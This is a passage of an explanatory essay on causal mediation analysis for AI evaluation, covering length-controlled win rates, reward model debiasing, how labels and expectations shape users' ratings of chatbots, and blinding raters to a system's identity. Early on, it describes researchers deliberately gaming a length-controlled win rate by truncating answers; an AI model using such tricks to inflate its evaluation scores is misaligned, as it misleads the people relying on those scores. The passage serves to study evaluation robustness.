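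The main objection to the method is that there may be too few answers of comparable length. If a model nearly always writes more than the baseline, hardly any pairs have a $\Delta$ near zero, and the corrected win rate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* lists the formal requirement, *positivity*, that the mediator values used in the calculation must have some chance of occurring. The tone example also comes close to having too few comparable conversations. With 400 users of the new version, only 50 conversations would be plain. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% interval around the average of 4.9 extends about a third of a point either way.

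Dubois and colleagues raise this objection against a rival method, which averages a model's win rates on answers longer and shorter than the baseline's. Its estimates become unstable when one of the two groups is small. But their own regression can go wrong in a similar way, as their attempt to cheat it shows. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. They then added a penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, which lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

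Researchers have since used length-controlled win rates to judge new training methods. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this and also tried to make the answers in each training pair more comparable. They had GPT-4 Turbo lightly revise a smaller model's answers, then paired each original with its revision. The two shared 43% of their vocabulary on average, compared with 18% for pairs written by different models. But these revisions don't isolate length or tone, because the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to make the answers clearer, more correct and more engaging.

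More recent work applies the controlled direct effect to the rater's internal workings. The rater here is a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers often use its scores to train a chatbot. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, treat the difference between two answers' scores as a total effect. They looked for neurons, the network's small computing units, whose activity went up or down with length, paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks or words repeated from the prompt. Whenever the reward model scored an answer, they set each of these neurons (less than 2% of the total) to its median activity over a set of examples.

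This has an advantage over regression because the researchers set the mediator themselves and rerun the reward model. They could also calculate a natural direct effect by scoring one answer with the neuron activity that the other had produced, although medians worked better on their benchmarks. However, it is hard to know what the neurons represent. Some that vary with length may also carry information about content, and neurons outside that group may still carry information about length.

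The gains were small. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, accuracy rose from 88.96% to 89.13% for one reward model and from 86.68% to 86.80% for another. Simply deducting points for length gave the same accuracy for the first model and 89.67% for the second, but lowered accuracy for both when the better answer was longer. Chatbots trained on the adjusted scores had higher length-controlled win rates in all four combinations that Shinoda and colleagues tried, by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points, but their other scores did not always improve.

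### Randomising systems does not randomise tone

With human raters, nobody can reach in and set one part of the process, so the analysis has to rely on assumptions. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* lists four for the natural effects. In the example, they are:

- Nothing unmeasured influences both the version a user gets and the tone.
- Nothing unmeasured influences both the version and the rating.
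- Nothing unmeasured influences both the tone and the rating.
- Nothing that the version affects influences both the tone and the rating.

The company assigned versions at random, so it can rely on the two assumptions about what influences the version. But it did not assign tone at random, so a user's problem or mood may have influenced both the tone and the rating.

This could make the whole calculation wrong. Suppose half of all users have an easy problem and half a hard one, and that tone has no effect on ratings at all. With the old version, users with easy problems give an average of 6.0 and those with hard problems 4.0. With the new version, the averages are 6.6 and 4.6. Both versions are warm more often when the problem is easy:

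| Version | Easy problems among plain conversations | Easy problems among warm conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | 65% |
| New | 15% | 55% |

The old version's warm conversations then average 0.65 × 6.0 + 0.35 × 4.0 = 5.3, and its plain ones average 4.8. For the new version, the averages are 5.7 and 4.9. The true indirect effect here is zero, and the new version's entire gain of 0.6 is direct. Because these averages and the shares of warm conversations exactly match the company's table, a larger sample would not reveal the mistake.

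If the company can measure how hard each problem was, it can compare warm and plain conversations about equally hard problems and average the results. This works because the difficulty was set before the conversation, so neither version could change it. The company could do the same with the user's mood at the start, if it asked about it beforehand.

There is also a less visible assumption behind the natural effects. They require the average rating of the new version in the tone that the old version would have used, and no user who talks to just one version provides that. To calculate it from ordinary data, Pearl assumes that

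$$Y(\text{new}, m) \perp M(\text{old}) \mid W,$$

where $W$ stands for characteristics measured beforehand and $\perp$ means "is independent of". In words, among users who are alike in $W$, knowing what tone the old version would have used says nothing about how they would rate the new version in tone $m$.

Robins and Greenland had already shown that direct and indirect effects can't be separated without special assumptions, even in a trial that gives every person both treatments in turn. Richardson and Rotnitzky add that no randomised experiment could test this one, because it links what would happen to the same person in two incompatible situations. Some statisticians therefore object to using natural effects at all, because they think a causal claim should be reducible to an experiment somebody could run. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, Pearl accepts that his approach departs from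 this principle and replies that causation is a more basic idea than intervention. Much of the dispute had taken place in technical journals, and Naimi et al. (2014) review it for epidemiologists.

For single answers, AI researchers, unlike doctors, can send the same message to both versions and see which tone each one uses. If they can then rewrite the new version's answer in the old version's tone without changing anything else, people can rate that combination directly. This is much harder with whole conversations, because the user's second message depends on the first reply.

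### When content affects the tone

The assumption most likely to fail for AI systems is that nothing the version affects influences both tone and rating, because the version affects content, and content influences both. The new version may give better advice, which raises the rating, and it is easier to sound warm when reporting a solution than when explaining that there isn't one. Refusals are another example, since they often come in a formal tone and many users dislike them whatever the tone.

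Measuring the content isn't enough to estimate the natural effects. Suppose each version solves half of all problems, and the old version is warm when it solves the problem and plain when it fails. Users rate the new version 4 when it fails in either tone, 5 when it solves the problem in a plain tone and 7 when it solves it in a warm tone. If both versions solve the same problems, giving the new version the old one's tone makes all its successes warm, and its average rating is (7 + 4) / 2 = 5.5. If each version solves exactly the problems that the other fails on, all the new version's successes become plain, and its average is (5 + 4) / 2 = 4.5. A company that gives each user only one version would collect the same data in both cases, because it would learn how often each version succeeds but not whether they solve the same problems.

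*Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* describes the problem with this kind of confounder in a medical study. Leaving it out of the analysis leaves the relationship between the mediator and the outcome confounded, but adjusting for it in the ordinary way is also wrong because the treatment affects it. In the rating example, comparing the versions only where their content is equally good would remove better advice from the direct effect, although better advice may be the main thing the company wants to measure.

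### What can still be estimated

The total effect of 0.6 is safe, because it depends only on the random assignment of versions. The controlled direct effect also survives if the company measures the content well and nothing else influences both tone and rating. With $L$ for the type of content, the average rating of version $a$ in tone $m$ is

$$E[Y(a, m)] = \sum_{l} E[Y \mid a, l, m]\; P(l \mid a).$$

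The company first finds the average rating for each type of content among version $a$'s conversations in tone $m$. It then weights these averages by how often version $a$ produces each type of content across all tones. Suppose the new version solves 70% of problems overall but only 30% in plain conversations, and that plain conversations average 5.6 when the problem is solved and 4.6 when it is not. The raw average for plain conversations is 4.9, as in the company's table. Weighted by the overall success rate instead, the average is 0.7 × 5.6 + 0.3 × 4.6 = 5.3. The raw average was low mainly because most plain conversations did not solve the problem.

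Richardson and Rotnitzky stress that a controlled effect makes sense only if the analyst can describe how to set the mediator. "Make it warm" could mean adding a sentence of sympathy, praising the user or using exclamation marks, and each might change the rating by a different amount. The company needs to define warmth more narrowly before the effect of setting it has a clear meaning.

*Interventional effects* are a substitute for natural effects. As *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains, they shift the overall distribution of the mediator instead of giving each person the value they would have had under the other treatment. For tone, the company would estimate the new version's average rating if 40% of its conversations, chosen at random, were warm, the same share as with the old version. The company then doesn't need to know which problems both versions solve. In the example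 where each version solves half the problems and the old one is warm half the time, half of the new version's successes would be warm, and its average rating would be 5.0 whether or not the versions solve the same problems.

The drawback is that the parts may no longer add up to the effect the company measured. Suppose the new version is also warm exactly when it succeeds. Its ratings average 5.5, but they would average only 5.0 if a lottery assigned the same amount of warmth. Part of its rating comes from being warm at the right moments, and the lottery removes that timing. Interventional effects also don't remove confounding by unmeasured variables. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?* makes this point about its own data, which lacked disease severity. The effects it estimates are still well defined, but the estimates don't adjust for severity.

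For unmeasured confounders, a *sensitivity analysis* calculates how the result would change if they were present. Suppose some hidden feature of the user's problem raises ratings of the new version by $\delta$ points in either tone, and is more common in its warm conversations than in its plain ones by a proportion $g$. The feature then accounts for $\delta g$ of the 0.8 points between the new version's warm and plain conversations. The corrected indirect effect is

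$$0.475 \times (0.8 - \delta g),$$

and the direct effect is whatever remains of 0.6:

| Hidden bias, $\delta g$ | Through tone | Not through tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.285 | 0.315 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

The last row is the example with easy and hard problems. Easy problems raised ratings by 2 points and were 40 percentage points more common in the new version's warm conversations, which gives a bias of 0.8. If easy problems raised ratings by only 1 point, tone would still account for 0.19 points of the rise. The company can check whether a bias that large is realistic, for example by having people judge the difficulty of a few hundred conversations.

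This formula covers only features that the version can't change, such as the user's problem. *Sensitivity analysis for direct and indirect effects* develops a method for confounders that the treatment affects, as a new version affects content. The analyst must still choose plausible strengths for influences that can't be estimated from the data. Calculating the full range of effects compatible with the data avoids these guesses, but the range is often too wide to be informative.

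## Expectations that change the conversation as well as the rating

The label above a live chat can affect the rating by changing how the user judges the answers (the *perception route*). It can also change what the user writes, and therefore the replies being rated (the *conversation route*). If praise for a new model raises its ratings only by the perception route, users get the same answers as before, whereas the conversation route gives them different and perhaps better ones.

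### One chatbot, three descriptions

Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues studied how expectations affect both the conversation and the rating in an experiment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, they had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. They randomly assigned people to three groups and told the first that the chatbot had no motives, the second that it cared about users' well-being, and the third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. In each group, half the people talked to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, and half to ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

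Of the people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed the description, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and 44% of those told it was manipulative. People told it was caring also rated its mental health advice higher, although the description did not change the program.

The conversations also became more positive over time when users believed the chatbot was caring, and more negative when they believed it was manipulative. Pataranutaporn explains this as a feedback loop in which a friendlier message gets a friendlier reply.

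The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence about ratings, because the researchers randomised the descriptions but not whether people believed them. Cheerful people may be more trusting and more pleasant to talk to. People also reported their beliefs after the chat, so some may have decided that the chatbot cared because the conversation had gone well. Comparing the three groups as assigned would avoid both problems. MIT News reports that the descriptions changed the conversations, but it describes the change mainly in terms of what people believed.

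The comparison with ELIZA gives some support to the conversation route. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* reports that the expectation effect was absent with ELIZA, while MIT News reports only that it was weaker. If the descriptions affected only perception, they should have changed ELIZA's ratings too. But people may have found ELIZA too limited for any claim about its motives to seem credible.

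*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) varied a model's reputation instead of its motives. Each of the 162 participants used one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. They first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the weakest, middle or strongest model in that family, regardless of which one the participant would use, so it could oversell, undersell or correctly describe the participant's model. Participants then worked with their model to recreate an image, write to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

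Before the tasks, participants whose model had been oversold to them rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 for those whose model had been undersold. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed with use but did not close. Two thirds of the oversold group used one of the weakest models, while two thirds of the undersold group used one of the strongest, so the remaining gap probably understates the effect of the description.

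The same imbalance makes the results on behaviour harder to interpret. In the acronym task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, while undersold participants wrote longer ones and treated the model more as a collaborator. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the description, but people with a weak model may have sent more messages because its suggestions were poor. Comparing people who used the same model under different descriptions would be more informative.

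The description had no significant effect on the quality of people's work, as scored by GPT-5. Using a model one level better raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations, and moving the description up one level (for example, from undersold to correctly described) raised it by 0.14 (p = 0.28). That p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.39, so the data don't exclude an effect almost as large as that of a better model. GPT-5's scores also correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. The study may therefore have missed a real effect of the description on quality.

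Through habit, a label may keep affecting a user's conversations, and so their ratings, long after the user has forgotten it. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analysed on the order of a million chat logs and found that users settled into ways of phrasing requests within three to five sessions. Model updates led them to explore again. The logs don't record users' expectations, but the findings suggest that people initially talk to a new version in ways they learned from the old one.

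### Why randomising the label is not enough

A *path-specific effect* is the part of an effect that travels only along one chosen chain of causes. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) defines it using a causal diagram in which arrows on the chosen path carry the values that would arise under the new label, and all other arrows carry the values that would arise under the old one.

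For the chatbot, let $B(l)$ be the belief a user would hold after seeing label $l$, where 1 means "caring" and 0 means "no motives". Let $C(b)$ be the conversation that the user would have with belief $b$, and let $Y(b, c)$ be the rating they would give conversation $c$ while holding that belief. With $E$ again standing for the average over users, the effect through the conversation route is

$$E[Y(B(0), C(B(1)))] - E[Y(B(0), C(B(0)))].$$

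In the first term, the user writes as if told that the chatbot cares, but perceives the replies as if told that it has no motives. No one can do both, because each user has only one belief during a conversation. Randomising the label therefore gives its total effect, but not the part in the first term.

Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a *recanting witness*. It must be a variable other than the original cause, and it must meet three conditions:

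- The cause affects it along a chosen path.
- It affects the outcome along a chosen path.
- It also affects the outcome along a path that the analyst has excluded.

Expectation meets all three conditions for a "recanting witness", since the label affects it and it affects the rating both through the conversation and through perception. The term refers to a witness who tells different stories to different listeners. Avin and colleagues prove that, in general, no set of experiments on the variables in the diagram can determine a path-specific effect when there is a recanting witness.

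In an invented example, 80% of users expect warmth if told that the chatbot cares, and 40% do if told that it has no motives. Users who expect warmth write in a friendly way and get a friendly conversation, while the others get an unfriendly one. Everyone rates an unfriendly conversation 4. Users who expect warmth rate a friendly conversation 7, and users who don't would rate it 5. The average rating is then 6.4 under the "caring" label and 5.2 under the "no motives" label, so the label's total effect is 1.2 points.

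These figures fit at least two different populations:

| Users who expect warmth | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Under both labels | 40% | 20% |
| Only if told "caring" | 40% | 60% |
| Only if told "no motives" | 0% | 20% |
| Under neither label | 20% | 0% |

In population B, a fifth of users react against the "caring" label, perhaps because they distrust a program that claims to care. The conversation route accounts for 0.4 points in population A and none in population B. An experiment that randomises labels would produce the same data in both populations, because it shows how many people believe each label but not whether the same people would believe both.

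The problem would disappear if everybody believed whatever label they saw, or if researchers could set the expectation directly. Expectation would then be the cause itself, and the conversation would be an ordinary mediator. But only 44% of people accepted that the chatbot was manipulative, so labels don't set beliefs directly. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as another exception. In the example, if expecting warmth and having a friendly conversation each added a fixed number of points, the shares of 80% and 40% would be enough to calculate the effect along each route. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) warns more generally that unbiased estimates of path-specific effects depend on assumptions about how the causes are connected.

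### Replaying conversations under new labels

Researchers can separate how expectations change the conversation from how they change its perception by having one person talk to the system and another rate the conversation. They randomly assign labels to users and record the conversations. They then show the transcripts to new raters and assign each rater a label independently of the one the user saw. The user's label can then affect the rating only through the conversation, and the rater's label only through the rater's perception of it.

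*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a general theory with the similar aim of asking only questions about mediation that a future randomised trial could answer.

If the raters in the example respond to labels exactly as the users do, the average ratings would be:

| | Rater told "no motives" | Rater told "caring" |
|---|---|---|
| User told "no motives" | 4.72 | 5.04 |
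| User told "caring" | 5.44 | 6.08 |

Changing the user's label raises the rating by 0.72 or 1.04 points, depending on what the rater was told. Changing the rater's label raises it by 0.32 or 0.64 points, depending on what the user was told. These figures are the same for populations A and B, so an experiment can estimate them.

However, they are not the path-specific effects of the original question. When both labels change together, the rating rises by 1.36 points in replay but by 1.2 in live use. In a live chat, only people who expect warmth have friendly conversations, whereas replay also shows those conversations to sceptics. Like the interventional effects used for tone, replay breaks a connection within each person. It shows whether a label leads to conversations that other people rate more highly, which is often what a developer wants to know.

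Using these results to explain live users' ratings requires several assumptions. The same label must give raters and users the same expectations, and those expectations must affect equally how they perceive an answer. Raters must also see everything in the transcript that mattered to the user, but someone who has spent half an hour describing a real problem may care about a reply that a stranger skims. Finally, the transcript must not reveal the user's label, as it would if the user wrote "I know you're only trying to sell me something."

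Researchers can test part of this by measuring users' and raters' expectations, then comparing each user's ratings with those of raters who had the same expectations and read that user's conversation. If the ratings differ, the raters are poor substitutes for the users.

Researchers could also have the users themselves rate the conversation again under a new label. Keung and So did this by telling clients that their "human" counsellor had been a chatbot. The second rating still draws on everything the user knows, but users will remember their first rating and may resent the deception.

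### When annotators agree with each other but not with the user

*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of whether outsiders can rate conversations as users would. The researchers analysed a year of conversations with an assistant that guided people through recipes and do-it-yourself tasks on Amazon's Alexa devices. Users could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. Three annotators later read 100 of these conversations, 20 for each user score, and rated them from the user's point of view.

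Ferreira and colleagues treated scores of 1 and 2 as negative and the rest as positive. On this measure, the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time (a correlation of 0.70) but with the users only 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.24).

Ferreira and colleagues attribute the gap to annotators' stricter standards, because annotators gave an average score of 2.7 and users gave 3.4. But 3.4 seems to be the users' average across all the rated conversations. The annotators' sample had 20 conversations at each user score, so the users' average for that sample is exactly 3.0, and the difference in strictness is probably closer to 0.3 points.

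Strictness alone could not produce so much disagreement. If the annotators had rejected every conversation that users rated 3 and agreed with the users about all the others, the two sets of verdicts would still match in 80% of conversations and correlate at 0.67.

Random noise in the users' ratings is another possible explanation, since some people may have picked a number just to end the session. The correlation between two noisy measures of the same thing can't exceed about $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, where each $r$ is how well a measure would correlate with a repeat of itself. If $r$ is 0.70 for the annotators, it would have to be about 0.08 for the users to explain a correlation of 0.24, which would make the users' ratings almost entirely noise. More likely, users also responded to something that the annotators could not see or considered less important.

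The user of a cooking assistant knows whether the kitchen had the right ingredients, how long each reply took and whether the soup was too salty. All of this could affect the rating, but a transcript may show none of it. Users who completed a task gave an average rating of 4.17, while those who never started one gave 3.05. But none of the 39 conversation features that Ferreira and colleagues measured had a correlation with ratings above 0.26.

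Raters outside a conversation can agree with each other partly because they lack the same information. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer for someone, a language model was given the full need behind each request, played the user and rated the result. Two people and an automated judge outside the conversation rated 990 results without seeing the full need. The people agreed more with the judge (0.52 and 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than with the simulated user, but the simulated user's ratings were better at separating successes from failures.

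This simulated user knew exactly what was needed to rate correctly, but a real user may know less. People who ask for medical advice know what worries them but often don't know whether the answer is right. Expectations may also explain some of the gap between users and annotators. Alexa's owners had beliefs about it before they started, and the annotators may not have shared them.

Replay is probably least reliable for ratings of warmth, because outsiders scored rapport inconsistently in the study by Müller and colleagues. Yet a label such as "caring" would probably change those ratings most. Outsiders' ratings can also differ widely from users' ratings. In one conversation collected by Numaya and colleagues, a user who talked about a big move gave the system 4 out of 5 for empathy but only 1 for how much they liked the conversation. The three outsiders who read it gave it an average of 3.67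 for liking.

### Asking users about the steps in between

Researchers can also keep the user as the only rater and measure the intermediate steps with a questionnaire. A company might ask users whether the assistant felt warm, competent and trustworthy, then treat each answer as a mediator between the system and the overall rating.

With several mediators, the usual linear model estimates two numbers for each mediator $k$. The number $a_k$ is how much the new system changes the mediator. The number $b_k$ is how much the outcome rises with the mediator when the system and the other mediators stay the same. The indirect effect through mediator $k$ is $a_k b_k$, and

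$$\text{total effect} = c' + \sum_k a_k b_k,$$

where $c'$ is the direct effect that remains. As with tone, randomly assigning the system justifies a causal reading of $a_k$ but not of $b_k$.

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) reports a randomised trial that used this method. Employed adults set career goals after talking to a chatbot called Leon, after answering written questions on similar topics, or without help. They then rated how accountable they felt and how far the goals reflected their own values. Two weeks later, they rated their progress on a seven-point scale.

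The chatbot group reported more progress than the group without help (3.45 against 3.02), but not clearly more than the written-question group (3.34, p = 0.54). Compared with the written questions, the chatbot raised felt accountability by about 0.51 points, and each extra point of accountability was associated with about 0.3 points more progress. The indirect effect through accountability was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.31. There was no sign of an indirect effect through personal values.

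The paper's title combines results from two different comparisons. The chatbot clearly improved progress compared with no help, but the indirect effect through accountability was significant only in the comparison with written questions. Yet the chatbot raised accountability more when compared with no help (0.68 standard deviations) than when compared with written questions (0.43). If accountability were the main mechanism, one would expect the indirect effect to be larger in the comparison with no help.

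Another problem is that each person reported both accountability and progress. People who tend to choose high numbers, or who are generally optimistic, will score higher on both even if accountability has no effect. The two measures correlated at 0.19. A stable trait that correlated at 0.44 with each of them could produce that correlation by itself, since 0.44 × 0.44 is about 0.19. The two-week gap means later progress can't have influenced the earlier answer about accountability, but it doesn't remove the effect of a lasting trait.

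People who felt more accountable were also more willing to recommend the goal-setting tool (a correlation of 0.50), and that willingness predicted progress better than accountability did (0.30 against 0.19). The accountability questions may therefore have partly measured how much people liked the tool. Dropout is also a concern, because only 323 of the 517 people remained in the analysis. In the written-question group, 53 people dropped out during the first session, when the app made them spend at least 20 minutes on the questions.

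Adding mediators did not settle the mechanism, because a different choice of mediator would have suggested a different mechanism. In an exploratory analysis of the chatbot and written-question groups, Schimpf and colleagues added goal specificity as a mediator alongside accountability. The indirect effect was 0.27 through specificity and 0.14 through accountability. Their sum is more than three times the difference in progress between the full groups, so both could be right only if something else about the chatbot held people back. In the comparison with no help, a model with perceived structured reflection as its only mediator gave an indirect effect of 0.46, slightly more than the whole difference.

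The model also assumes that the mediators don't affect one another. But a specific goal, such as sending three applications by Friday, may make people feel more accountable. Specificity would then affect progress both directly and through accountability, which would make it a recanting witness for some of the paths, as expectation is for ratings.

Ratings of AI systems have the same problem with self-reports. Morabito and colleagues found that users' impressions of a model improved by about half a standard deviation more for each standard deviation increase in how well they said it had met their expectations. The quality of the work had no significant relation to the change. They conclude that impressions change because of users' experience rather than the model's output. But users reported both their impressions and whether the model had met their expectations, while the quality scores came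 from GPT-5 and were noisy. Quality would therefore show a weaker relation even if it mattered just as much. Morabito and colleagues reply that users answered the two sets of questions at different times and on different scales, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove the influence of a user's general attitude.

Numaya and colleagues compared users' and outsiders' ratings of how closely the system's style matched the user's. The users' ratings correlated strongly with how much they liked the conversation (0.75 for emotional topics and 0.67 for factual ones), but the outsiders' ratings correlated only weakly with the users' liking. Users may have noticed a similarity that outsiders missed, or they may have judged the style more similar because they liked the conversation.

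Manipulating the mediator would help decide between such explanations. Schimpf and colleagues call for trials that isolate features of the chatbot, such as asking for a future commitment. For example, everyone could use the same chatbot, but it would tell a randomly chosen half that it will check on their progress. Optimists and people who tend to choose high numbers would be equally common in both groups, so those traits could not explain a difference in progress.

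Such a trial would show the effect of the announcement, but not necessarily that accountability causes it. The announcement might also work as a reminder, or lead people to choose easier goals. The case for accountability would be stronger if several ways of raising it, such as a weekly call from a colleague, improved progress by a similar amount. It would be stronger still if the researchers counted applications sent instead of asking people whether they felt on track.

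## Hiding the source from raters, and checking that it stayed hidden

The experiments so far gave people labels to test how the labels changed their ratings. An evaluator who only wants to compare two systems can leave the labels out. *Blinding* means keeping raters from knowing which system or author produced what they rate. Researchers often also blind other people who could influence the result.

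### Who needs to be blind

Blinding a user means hiding the system's name for the whole conversation, as Chatbot Arena does until the vote. This prevents the name from affecting either how the user judges the responses or how they talk to the system. A third-party rater needs a transcript with the name removed, including wherever the system mentions it.

Experimenters can influence ratings too, for example by sounding more enthusiastic when they introduce the new model. Khadpe and colleagues avoided this by keeping their human operator blind to the experimental condition.

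Analysts who know which result favours their employer may make different decisions about which ratings to exclude and which comparisons to report. In the trial reported in *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*, one employee of the sponsor kept the key that showed which group had the real device until the analysis was complete. An AI company could similarly give its analysts ratings labelled only "system 1" and "system 2".

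Blinding removes the label effect. It leaves every difference in behaviour, including style, so a longer or warmer answer keeps whatever advantage its length or warmth brings. It also leaves raters free to guess the source, which can bring expectations back by another chain:

- behaviour → guess about the source → expectation → what the rater perceives → rating

### How answers reveal their source

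Language models write distinctively enough for a program to tell them apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models of 2024. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, where random guessing would score 20%. With four smaller open models, it scored 96.3%. The score was still 93.0% when the researchers told those four models to write one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they told them to use plain text without formatting. The first word or part of a word was enough to score about 50%, so even an opening such as "Certainly!" can help identify the model.

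Formatting reveals a lot about which model wrote a response, even without the words. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites 73.1% accuracy in telling the five chat models apart using only headings, lists and similar elements.

These figures show how much information about the source an answer contains, and raters probably use only some of it. Raters haven't studied 10,000 labelled answers, though someone who uses ChatGPT every day has read a lot of its prose. Related models are also harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier scored 59.8% on four sizes of the same model, where guessing would score 25%. A company comparing two versions of its own assistant may therefore find blinding easier, unless the update changed the tone.

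Language models used as judges may be harder to blind than people. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), the most advanced models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it.

In a live conversation, the user can ask the system its name, and it may answer. Response speed is another clue, because a model that pauses to reason before it replies is easy to tell from one that starts at once.

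### Asking raters to guess

*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* points out that most medical trials never check whether blinding worked. The usual check is to ask participants which treatment they think they had. For AI ratings, the evaluator would ask raters which system they think wrote the answer, how sure they are, and what gave it away. Their confidence helps to distinguish raters who recognised the system from those who guessed correctly.

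Asking raters to guess the source before they rate may prompt them to look for clues, while asking afterwards may lead them to base the guess on their rating. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, a study within two fertility trials, randomly assigned women to guess early or late. An evaluator could likewise have a random half of the raters guess first and check whether their ratings differ from the other raters' ratings.

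The guesses then need to be compared with chance, and the chance rate is easy to get wrong. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read counselling transcripts and judged whether the therapist was a human or an AI. They were right 56% of the time. The paper calls this lower than chance, which it puts at 67% because two thirds of the transcripts had an AI therapist. But 67% is the score of someone who answers "AI" every time. These experts answered "AI" about 56% of the time, and random guessing at that rate would be right about 52% of the time. Looking at each source separately is clearer. The experts answered "AI" for 57% and 60% of the transcripts from the two AI models, and for 51% of the human ones. They may have been slightly able to tell AI from human, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

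*Bang's blinding index* turns such guesses into one number for each source:

$$BI = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{don't know}}$$

The index is 1 if every rater guesses correctly, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if every rater guesses wrongly. Researchers commonly treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as a sign of good blinding, although Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, describe such cut-offs as ad hoc.

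Suppose the company with the new assistant hides the version names and asks 100 raters of each version which one they saw:

| Version rated | Guessed "new" | Guessed "old" | Don't know | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Old | 45 | 35 | 20 | −0.10 |

Raters of both versions tended to say "new", probably because they assumed that the company was testing something new, so the 0.20 for the new version looks like a borderline failure only when considered alone. Among those who guessed, 62.5% said "new" about the new version and 56.25% about the old one. The *simple blinding index* is the difference between these shares, here 0.06, so any effect of believing that the version is new would raise both averages by nearly the same amount.

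Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give a more extreme case from an acupuncture trial. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that it was real, which gives an index of 1, but 19 of the 21 who had the sham treatment also guessed that it was real. Because the two groups had nearly the same beliefs, those beliefs can't explain much of a difference between them. The simulations in *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios* support this reasoning, since the bias from patients' beliefs was small under effective blinding and largest when patients knew their treatment.

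A "don't know" answer is harder to interpret. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues imagine two groups of 100. In each, 15 people guess correctly, nobody guesses wrongly and 85 say they don't know. Bang's index is 0.15, which passes. The simple index ignores the 85 and gives 1, the worst possible value, because everyone who guessed was right. Some people who say "don't know" may have a suspicion. In *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, researchers asked participants who said "don't know" to guess anyway, and the index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. Each group had only 13 people, so a few answers were enough to produce these changes.

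He, Kwan and colleagues (2023), in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, used Bang's index to check whether cardiologists stayed blinded to the source of heart measurements. The cardiologists reviewed 3,495 heart scans, each with an initial measurement of how well the heart pumped, and corrected the measurement where they saw fit. An AI had made the measurement for a random half of the scans, and a sonographer, a specialist in taking such scans, for the rest. The cardiologists guessed the source correctly for 32.3% of scans and incorrectly for 24.2%, and were unsure about the others. Bang's index, calculated from the published counts, is 0.07 for the AI and 0.09 for the sonographers.

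The blinding was good but not perfect. The cardiologists could tell the two apart slightly, although He and colleagues conclude that they could not. When the cardiologists did guess, they were right 57% of the time, and the simple index that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculated for this trial is 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.19.

Hiding the source also meant that the cardiologists judged a restricted version of the AI. The AI could have traced the heart's outline in every beat, but He and colleagues showed only one beat so that its work would resemble a sonographer's. Removing clues to the source from a chatbot's answers creates the same problem, because those clues are part of the chatbot's behaviour.

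### Whether the guess changes the rating or the rating changes the guess

Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, took six readers' questions about mental health, with the experts' replies, from a Swedish newspaper's advice column. They had GPT-4 write a second reply to each question in the column's style and removed signs of AI writing such as bullet points. Forty-three licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated 208 replies from 1 to 5 for scientific quality and three kinds of empathy, without knowing who had written them, and guessed the author of each.

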